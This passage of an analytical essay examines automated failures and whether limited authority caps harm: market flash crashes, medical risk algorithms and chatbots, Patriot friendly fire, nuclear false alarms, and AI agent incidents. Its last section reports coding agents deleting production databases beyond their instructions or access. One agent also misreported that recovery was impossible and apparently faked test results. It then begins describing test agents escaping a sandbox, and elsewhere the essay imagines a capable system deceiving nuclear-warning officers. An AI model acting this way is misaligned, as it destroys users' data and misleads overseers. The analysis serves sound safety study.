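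These rules make a long automatic slide less likely but do not remove the reactions that drive one. According to a CFA Institute summary of research on the crash, the reforms should help but have not ruled out another flash crash with a different trigger. In 2013, American shares dropped briefly after hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House. American government bond prices also swung suddenly in October 2014.

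### Warnings about AI trading

Central banks now worry that AI could make cascades and correlated failures more likely. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that if many firms relied on similar models or data, they might take similar positions and react the same way under stress, amplifying a shock. This could happen even if each model worked as its owner intended. The committee also raised the possibility that a trading model could learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. Such a model would be pursuing the wrong goal, and circuit breakers might be less reliable against a model that had learned to profit from the conditions that trigger them.

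The committee was warning about what could happen and did not present a crash that AI had caused. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported in October 2025 that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI use in finance and lacked good data on it. The best evidence that automated traders can amplify one another's actions still comes from older programs, such as those of 2010. Kirilenko and colleagues could study that crash because the exchange's records identified every account. To measure the new danger, regulators would also need to know which accounts depend on the same AI model, which trading records do not show.

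## Medical algorithms: one that missed sepsis and one that predicted the wrong thing

Knight's staff could see within minutes that something was wrong. A hospital algorithm can make errors for years before anyone notices, because the errors affect scattered patients who were already ill, some of whom would have done badly anyway. Two American tools failed this way for different reasons. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model predicted sepsis poorly. A tool for selecting patients for extra care predicted its target well, but its makers had chosen the wrong target. Both tools only produced scores and could not treat patients themselves.

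### A sepsis alarm that missed two cases in three

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Each hour's delay in treatment is associated with 4% higher mortality, according to research cited in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health records, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Every 15 minutes, the model calculated a risk score from each patient's record, and hospitals could set high scores to trigger an alert.

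In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked these scores against the records of 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The Epic model had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.63. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model would have an AUROC of 1, and random guessing would have 0.5.

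With the alert set at a score of 6, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalizations but missed 1,709 cases of sepsis, or 67%. Random alerts at the same rate would have caught about 18% of the cases rather than 33%, so the scores carried some information. Only 843 of the 6,971 flagged hospitalizations, about one in eight, involved sepsis, and in most of those the doctors had already given antibiotics in time. The model flagged just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 flagged hospitalizations. Staff who receive that many unhelpful alerts may start to ignore them.

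Epic's own analysis was more favourable. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a co-author of the 2021 study said that Epic was not wrong, but had defined sepsis by billing codes alone and timed its onset differently.

Later research found that the model did no better than a coin toss when it used only data from before patients with sepsis had received treatment or tests, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The first version used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered them could raise the score. Some of the model's apparent skill therefore came from doctors who already suspected sepsis.

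### The second version

These results are for a model that Epic has since replaced, though not everywhere. Other evaluations of the first version found AUROCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. In 2022, Epic released a second version that uses a different statistical method and a clinical definition of sepsis. Hospitals can tune this version to their own patients.

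*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions in 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. The second version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the first version's from 0.65 to 0.84. With each hospital's threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged by the second version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first. Staff would still have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

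Another limitation of the second version is that Epic advises against relying on its scores in the first hour of a hospital stay unless a blood count is available. The researchers therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan.

In August 2025, four years after the critical study, Epic reported that more than 100 organizations were still using the first version, while 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second. Because a weak alarm doesn't crash, it keeps producing scores until somebody checks them and decides to replace it.

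### A tool that predicted cost instead of need

The second tool selected patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and more doctors' appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. They also had the patients' medical records and knew what the software's maker had designed it to predict, which outside researchers rarely know.

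The maker wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but need is hard to measure, so the tool used one year's insurance records to predict each patient's total medical costs in the next. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

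At the same score, Black patients were sicker than White patients. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poorer access to care, lower trust in the health system, and discrimination. The tool did not use race as an input, but because it ranked people on cost, it placed Black patients below equally ill White patients.

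Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect of correcting this in two ways. They first simulated removing the health gap by replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the two were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The second comparison better indicates what a new target would achieve in practice, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which a real tool would have to predict.

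The tool did not make the final decision, since doctors saw information about every patient above the 55th percentile and could recommend them for the programme. But the doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%.

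### A wrong goal that nobody misgeneralized

The cost tool learned to predict cost, as its makers intended, so its failure was not goal misgeneralization. Cost was a poor measure of patients' needs from the start, so the tool could go wrong even in familiar conditions. The mistake resembles the incomplete goal in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proxy theorem, except that their agent changes the world to raise its score, while this tool only sorted patients.

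The faulty-gauge test separates the two medical tools fairly well. More accurate cost data would not have helped the tool that predicted costs because, as Obermeyer and colleagues put it, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health". The sepsis model improved when Epic gave it a better method and local data. But Epic also switched from billing codes to a clinical definition of sepsis, so some of the improvement may have come from a better target.

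Predicting cost was a defensible choice, since the programmes exist partly to save money, and Obermeyer and colleagues call it reasonable. The whole industry did the same. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. The tool worked by that standard, which helps explain why the problem could go unnoticed.

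### Prediction errors are not injuries

Neither study counted injuries caused by an algorithm. The sepsis model raised no alert for the 1,709 cases that Wong, Otles and colleagues describe as missed, but doctors may have recognised and treated many of these patients anyway. A missing alert harms a patient only if staff would have acted sooner without the model, for example because they relied on it as FirstEnergy's operators relied on their alarm system. False alerts could also delay care by taking staff away from other patients, but the study did not measure this.

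The newer research has the same gap. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths. They also counted a patient as having sepsis only if the patient eventually received antibiotics and a laboratory culture. Their cases therefore exclude patients whom both the model and the doctors missed, for whom a working alarm would have mattered most.

Obermeyer and colleagues come closer to measuring harm. At the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure and diabetes than white patients. Other research links differences of that size to 7.6% higher mortality for blood pressure and 30% for diabetes. These figures describe how much sicker the Black patients were, which the tool did not cause. Estimating the harm the tool did would require knowing how much the programme would have helped the patients it left out.

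### Narrow authority capped both failures

The sepsis model could only raise an alert or fail to raise one. The cost tool could influence which patients got a place in a programme. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* notes that such programmes have limited capacity, so giving one patient a place means excluding another.

That lets us roughly estimate the most harm the tool could have done through enrolment. The data covered about 100,000 patient-years, each being one patient observed for one year, and the programme enrolled 1.3% of them, or about 1,300. At worst, the tool could have given all 1,300 places to the wrong people. Its actual effect was smaller, since selecting by predicted health would have raised Black patients' share of places by ten percentage points, or about 130 places.

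The cost tool predicted the wrong thing competently, but the wrong goal did not by itself remove the limit on harm, because the tool could not enroll more patients or stop anyone from changing its target. When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the maker, it repeated their analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Together they then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

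This weakens the contrast between incompetence and wrong goals, at least for tools that only give advice. If limiting a tool's authority protects people from a bad sepsis alarm, it also protects them from a bad cost prediction. A defender of the self-limiting claim can accept this, because the warning about wrong goals is about systems capable enough to escape such limits.

Even if a tool can do only limited harm at each hospital, the total can be large, because errors in the same direction add up. By industry estimates, tools of this type assessed about 200 million Americans a year. If the proportions at the hospital studied held for all of them, which is far from certain, a health-based rule would have given Black patients about 260,000 more places a year.

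### Language models that give medical advice

Doctors now ask language models much broader questions than whether a patient has sepsis. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, updated with tests from 2026) uses 100 real cases in which a doctor had asked a specialist for written advice, plus 1,000 variants of those cases. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm, and the researchers then counted how often following a system's advice directly would risk severe harm.

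Across 20 recent language models and four specialised medical tools, the figure ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. Doing nothing carried a risk of severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any of the systems.

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized experiment with 101 American physicians who were not specialists in the cases' fields. Each wrote treatment plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to the language model GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI modestly improved the plans, but physicians who used it still scored below the best models working alone, partly because they left out good recommendations the model had made. Human approval limits the harm a bad recommendation can do, but it can also block a good one. The experiment scored written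 plans and did not measure patient outcomes.

Consumer chatbots advise people without a doctor in between. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which offers health guidance directly to the public. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 descriptions of patients and varied details such as race, sex and whether relatives played down the symptoms, which gave 960 responses. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency. Three physicians had set the correct answers from clinical guidelines.

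In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, or 52%, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. Those responses covered only two conditions. The chatbot made the error in 28 of 32 responses about a severe asthma attack and 5 of 32 about a dangerous complication of diabetes. In an additional test with four textbook emergencies, including stroke, it made no such error in 128 responses. Pooling all six conditions would lower the rate to 17%, so the 52% figure depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose. They also did not give the same cases to doctors or nurses for comparison.

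A safeguard also failed in the same study. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, a crisis-line banner appeared in all 16 responses when the description contained only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results, even though the danger to the patient was the same.

A separate test of general-purpose chatbots on respiratory questions found lower error rates. In 50 high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency in 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%, according to *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*. Ramaswamy and colleagues used different cases and products, so these results do not show that the asthma problem has gone away.

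A chatbot that only gives advice has little authority, and a wrong answer usually endangers one person. But ChatGPT Health has millions of users, and it gave the wrong advice in 28 of 32 versions of the same asthma attack. Many people who described similar symptoms could therefore have received the same bad advice until OpenAI changed the system.

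## Weapons: Patriot missile batteries and nuclear early warning

When a missile battery misidentifies an aircraft, the crew can't ignore the error the way a patient can ignore a chatbot's bad advice. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets and killed three airmen. Nuclear early-warning systems have also made errors. In 1979, 1980 and 1983, American and Soviet computers reported missile attacks that were not happening, and each time people decided that the warning was false.

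### A Tornado mistaken for a missile

The US Army uses Patriot batteries to shoot down missiles and aircraft. Hawley (2017), a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has studied Patriot for more than 35 years, explains how it works in *Patriot Wars*. Its software classifies the objects that its radar tracks. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where objects are much easier to misidentify.

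Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters) flying straight at the battery. The battery's crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both men in the Tornado.

According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot identified anti-radiation missiles partly by their flight path. The criteria were very broad, covering many missile models from around the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The inquiry board thought the Army should have based the criteria on the threat from Iraq.

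A second check, identification friend or foe (IFF), should have saved the aircraft. The battery sends a radio signal, and a friendly aircraft replies with a code. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not indicate. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery did not have it loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and knew less about what else was in the air.

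American investigators attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed IFF and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed eight contributing factors, including the Army's training, which taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

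### The Navy jet

Commanders then tried to add a human check. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Hawley writes that the system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

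The official American account differs from Hawley's, in which the officer did not intend to fire. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet itself for a missile. Each report made the other operators more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of these incidents.

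If Central Command is right, the operators gave too much weight to the agreement between the batteries. Two batteries of the same type can make the same mistake about the same aircraft, so the second report was weaker confirmation than a report from a different kind of sensor.

### Two errors in 41,000 flights

In the 30 days of the campaign, Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and wrongly shot down two coalition aircraft. The two shootdowns made up 18% of its 11 engagements, which the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that time, according to the Defense Science Board, so Patriot shot down about one in every 20,500 flights. When friendly flights outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, even a very low rate of misidentification can account for a large share of the shots.

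The board found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack better than airspace full of friendly aircraft. The operators were also poorly prepared to correct the system. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied".

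Automation also had benefits. The board counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles did any damage. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to obtain permission. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles after the ban.

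Both shootdowns were capability failures, since correct information about the targets would have prevented them. They also show that formal control over a system can be misleading. The crew that shot down the Tornado formally approved the launch, but they had a minute to decide, had little outside information and had been trained to trust the software. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

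### A simulated attack on live screens

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), run jointly by the United States and Canada, watches for missile attacks. During the Cold War, it sent warnings to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled America's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles.

On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack, but the radars were not detecting one. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, puts the number of missiles displayed at 1,400. NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war took off without him.

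The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* gives the familiar explanation for the false alarm, that a technician mistakenly loaded a training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the "wrong tape" story a distortion. It says NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data "inexplicably" reached the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure.

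GAO, Congress's auditor, had already warned the Air Force about NORAD's computers. Its report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* attributed the system's deficiencies to poor management and the attempt to adapt inadequate computers to the job. According to GAO, the Air Force accepted the deficient system in September 1979, two months before the simulated attack appeared.

### A 46-cent chip

The 1980 errors were much cruder. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check the lines. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent circuit apparently failed and replaced some of the zeros with twos at random.

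The worst of these alarms began at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a declassified memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, describes the sequence of events.

| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 missiles, then quickly 200. |
| Less than 2 | SAC orders its crews to their aircraft to start the engines. |
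| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles. |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 that have supposedly already landed. |
| 32 | The Pentagon ends its emergency conference. |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert. |

During the conference, Pacific Command also launched its airborne command post. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* why the duty officers soon concluded the data were false. No satellite or radar had detected a launch, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. NORAD's own screens never showed the false data because the information reached them by another route, but NORAD also could not see what it was sending to everyone else.

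Engineers installed a software fix, but it failed to catch the same error when it recurred on 6 June, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Brown told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious".

The official explanation leaves some doubt about whether the chip was at fault. Hart and Goldwater report that NORAD reproduced the error on 6 June by running the whole system as it had been set up three days earlier. But according to the National Security Archive, Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests.

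Historians also disagree about the date of the most famous episode of these years. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, received a call at 3 a.m. reporting a Soviet attack and was about to telephone the president when he learned that it was a false alarm. He had not woken his wife, because he thought everyone would soon be dead. The Archive's 2012 account dates the call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* date it to 3 June 1980. The hour of the call fits the later date better. The caller's report of 2,200 missiles also suggests the later date, because the faulty circuit would have produced a number made up of twos and zeros. But the story comes from a colleague's memoir, and the caller's first figure, 250, doesn't fit that pattern.

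### Petrov's decision

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 came at a more dangerous time. Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people. A 1990 American intelligence review found that the United States might have inadvertently put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" in 1983, according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015).

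Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a command centre near Moscow when the Soviet warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. In later interviews, he said that a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles, that he did not trust the new system, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The usual explanation is that the satellites mistook sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile exhaust.

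This account rests largely on the memories of Petrov and other Soviet officers, published years later, rather than on records from that night. It is also uncertain how close the alarm came to causing a war. Petrov could not launch missiles himself, and in 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have used nuclear weapons based on a single warning system. His judgement may have mattered enormously if that is wrong, but if it is right, his superiors would probably have looked for other evidence after any report of an attack.

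### Did people withhold the authority?

The reply that the deployment context limits the harm is hardest to defend for nuclear warning. A circuit that writes random twos has almost no competence, but its error could at worst have caused a nuclear war because the system around it included the weapons. Bundy's own argument had an exception for machines that could release weapons of mass destruction. The American warning computers could not do that, but they could send a false warning of attack to the people who controlled the weapons.

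Defenders of the self-limiting claim can answer that human control limited the harm from these failures. The computers had no authority to launch anything, and people did not authorize a launch when the warnings were false. Hart and Goldwater reached a similar conclusion about June 1980. They wrote that the electronics had produced false information, but that "the human part correctly evaluated it" and prevented any irrevocable reaction.

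Their figures support this up to a point. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 147 conferences about detections that might have indicated a threat to North America. They also held four of the more serious "threat assessment" conferences but never reached the final stage, which would have brought in the president.

Four good outcomes are weak evidence about the risk, however. Even if officers had a 50% chance of misjudging an alarm at that level, they would judge four in a row correctly one time in 16. The record is also biased, because a false alarm that led to nuclear war might have left nobody to study it.

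The officers in 1980 had unusually good reasons to doubt the warning. They could check the satellites and radars directly, and the false numbers made no sense. Humans also controlled the Patriot battery, but they had little independent information, and the aircraft's faulty IFF seemed to confirm the software's error. Human approval is a much better safeguard when the person has evidence that did not pass through the faulty system.

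The 1979 warning was more convincing because it came from a simulation designed to look like a Soviet attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that low tension between the United States and the Soviet Union helped people doubt it. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officials might have launched bombers, or worse, if the false alarms had coincided with a crisis or Soviet missile tests.

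Officers may also have very little time. When a radar indicated that a submarine off Oregon had launched a missile on 3 October 1979, Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, wondered how to use the remaining "four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). Hart and Goldwater attribute that day's alarm to a spent rocket close to falling out of orbit.

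The warning system still had some authority, because SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers at any sign of a missile attack. The false data therefore set off real military preparations within two minutes. Hart and Goldwater considered this prudent, since bombers on the ground would be easy targets and starting their engines did not commit them to an attack. But Soviet officers might have seen the preparations and responded with their own, much as trading programs reacted to one another in the flash crash. When reporters asked at the time whether this could start a chain reaction, a Pentagon official would not rule it out and said he hoped the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as America's.

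The defenders can therefore explain why the false alarms did no great harm, but they have not shown that people would withhold authority the next time. Governments can also give up some of this protection in advance. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter in case an American attack killed its leaders. According to the National Security Archive, if the leaders were out of contact and nuclear bombs had gone off, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missile force.

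### Is a limit this high worth anything?

Critics can accept everything the defenders say about authority and still object that a limit as high as nuclear war is useless, because a failure within that limit could destroy civilization.

This is right about the size of the harm. The DeepMind researchers who set AI mistakes aside were concerned with harm that significantly damages humanity, and a nuclear war would clearly qualify. Here, their argument depends entirely on an AI mistake being very unlikely to start one. Even at a small probability, the expected harm could exceed that of all the other accidents discussed so far. If a false alarm had a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing a war that killed a billion people, the average toll would be 1,000 deaths a year. That probability is only illustrative, since nobody knows the real one.

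The objection is weaker as an argument about which failure is more dangerous. Suppose a capable system in NORAD's position had tried to convince the officers that an attack was under way. It could have waited for a political crisis, shown every command post the same plausible attack instead of random numbers that differed between posts, and perhaps falsified the satellite and radar readings too. The worst outcome would be the same, but the capable system would be far more likely to cause it.

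After June 1980, NORAD also made changes that a capable system might try to get around but a faulty circuit could not. It removed the field for the number of missiles from its test messages and added a display showing what it was sending to the other posts. SAC told its duty officer to check NORAD's warnings against the sensors, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers.

So the deployment-context reply is still useful here, because it implies that governments can reduce the danger from incompetent machines by changing what happens after a warning, without first building a machine that never errs. This change can create risks of its own. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one, and Hart and Goldwater asked whether officers busy tracing an error could have handled a real attack that followed.

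### Human control in 2025 and 2026

The United States officially holds that people must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The Biden administration promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them. Congress declared in the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out such a decision requires positive human actions. President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

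In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command and control, though the United States and Russia voted against it. Such resolutions do not bind states, and the agreement between Biden and Xi included no way to check compliance.

These commitments cover the decision to launch more clearly than the information behind it. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command (SAC's successor), said in 2024 that AI would help commanders make decisions but must never make decisions for them. A government could keep that promise and still use AI to analyse warning data. The president would still formally be in control, but might have only a few minutes to question the AI's analysis. The false alarms suggest that the president's advisers would need access to sensor data that the AI had not processed.

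The rules for conventional weapons are looser. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not necessarily require a person to approve each shot. The directive exempts some operator-supervised systems from its senior review if they defend occupied bases or vehicles against attacks too fast or too large to handle manually. Patriot has an automatic mode for the same reason. States have discussed limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, and the current group of government experts is due to report to a review conference in November 2026.

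AI can also choose targets for people to approve. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine *+972* and the news site Local Call reported that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Six unnamed intelligence officers told them that staff often spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, which is less time than the Patriot crew had to decide about the Tornado. The officers said staff did this even though they knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. If the 37,000 and 10% figures are correct, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said the software was only a database for cross-checking intelligence.

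The reliability of AI weapons became publicly disputed in February 2026, when the Pentagon pressed the AI company Anthropic to allow all lawful military uses of its models. Anthropic refused to permit fully autonomous weapons, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI systems were not reliable enough for them. The Pentagon said that it did not want to use AI in weapons without human involvement, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful uses to allow.

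## AI agents in 2025 and 2026: deleted databases and a break-in

Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was that current AI is not reliable enough to act alone. AI agents already act alone on some companies' live computer systems. An *agent* here is a language model that developers have connected to tools so that it can run commands and take many steps towards a task. In two well-known accidents, a coding agent deleted a company's live data using access already within its reach. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into another company, Hugging Face. The deletions resemble the accidents with older software, while the break-in is evidence about whether a competent system can get past the limits of its deployment context.

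### A deletion during a code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported from his posts. This happened during a "code and action freeze", when nothing was supposed to change. Lemkin had also told the agent not to change any code without his permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

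Lemkin's freeze seems to have been only an instruction, because the agent could still alter the live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent in development had deleted data from the production database. He said this "should never be possible" and announced that Replit would separate development databases from production ones, according to SFist (2025).

The agent then also wrongly told Lemkin that restoring the earlier version of the database was impossible. He tried anyway and got his data back, as Vanlightly recounts. If he had believed the agent, a temporary loss might have become permanent. FirstEnergy's silent alarm did harm in a similar way in 2003, by misleading the people who could have limited the damage. Lemkin's agent had also reportedly produced fake data and fabricated test results, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page.

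When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked". This is poor evidence about the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible account of its own mistake whether or not the account is true. This agent had also just been wrong about the restoration.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

A case from April 2026 is better documented, though most of the account again comes from the customer. PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a coding agent had deleted the company's production database and its backups with a single command to Railway, the firm that hosted them. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Tom's Hardware.

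The agent was working in a test copy of the system when it ran into a problem with a login credential. Botcrawl reports that it searched through files unrelated to its task, found an access token for Railway, and used the token to delete the wrong storage volume. Features of the surrounding systems made this possible. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* lists three that Crane complained about: Railway did not ask for confirmation, it kept the backups on the same volume as the live data, and its tokens worked across test and live systems. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* reports that PocketOS had not realised the token allowed this kind of deletion, and warns that some details come from the agent's own report.

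The disruption lasted more than 30 hours, and some rental firms practically had to stop work. PocketOS began rebuilding its records by hand, but the data was eventually recovered, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*.

Whether this agent stayed within its access depends on what "access" means. The token was valid and Railway accepted it, so the agent did not have to defeat any security, but nobody had given it the token for this task. An employee who did the same would have exceeded their authority without breaking in.

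The PocketOS deletion was probably a capability failure under the faulty-gauge test. The agent appears to have been trying to fix the credential problem, and deleting the live data didn't help with that. The Replit deletion is harder to classify because that agent already had the most important information, the instruction to change nothing, and acted against it. It may have failed to apply the instruction or given more weight to finishing its work, and Lemkin's posts don't show which.

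The PocketOS failure ended after nine seconds because the command had finished and both the data and the backups were gone. This gives little support to the self-stopping reading of the claim, since no human supervisor could have stepped in that quickly. It fits the ceiling reading better. Someone could have worked out the worst case beforehand by checking what the token could delete and where Railway kept the backups, and a backup stored elsewhere would have made the worst case less severe. Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model.

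In the power-grid example from Marklund and colleagues, a random coding agent is harmless because people have to approve its changes. Lemkin had asked for that kind of approval, but the software let the agent act without it. Unlike the random agent, the agents in both incidents were competent enough to find a live database and issue a working command to delete it.

### Seven hundred agents and one target

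Hugging Face runs a platform on which people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack computer systems. Each agent had to exploit a specified weakness in a target program to obtain a hidden piece of text, the "flag". OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. For the test, it had turned off some of the safeguards that its public products use, to measure the models' full abilities.

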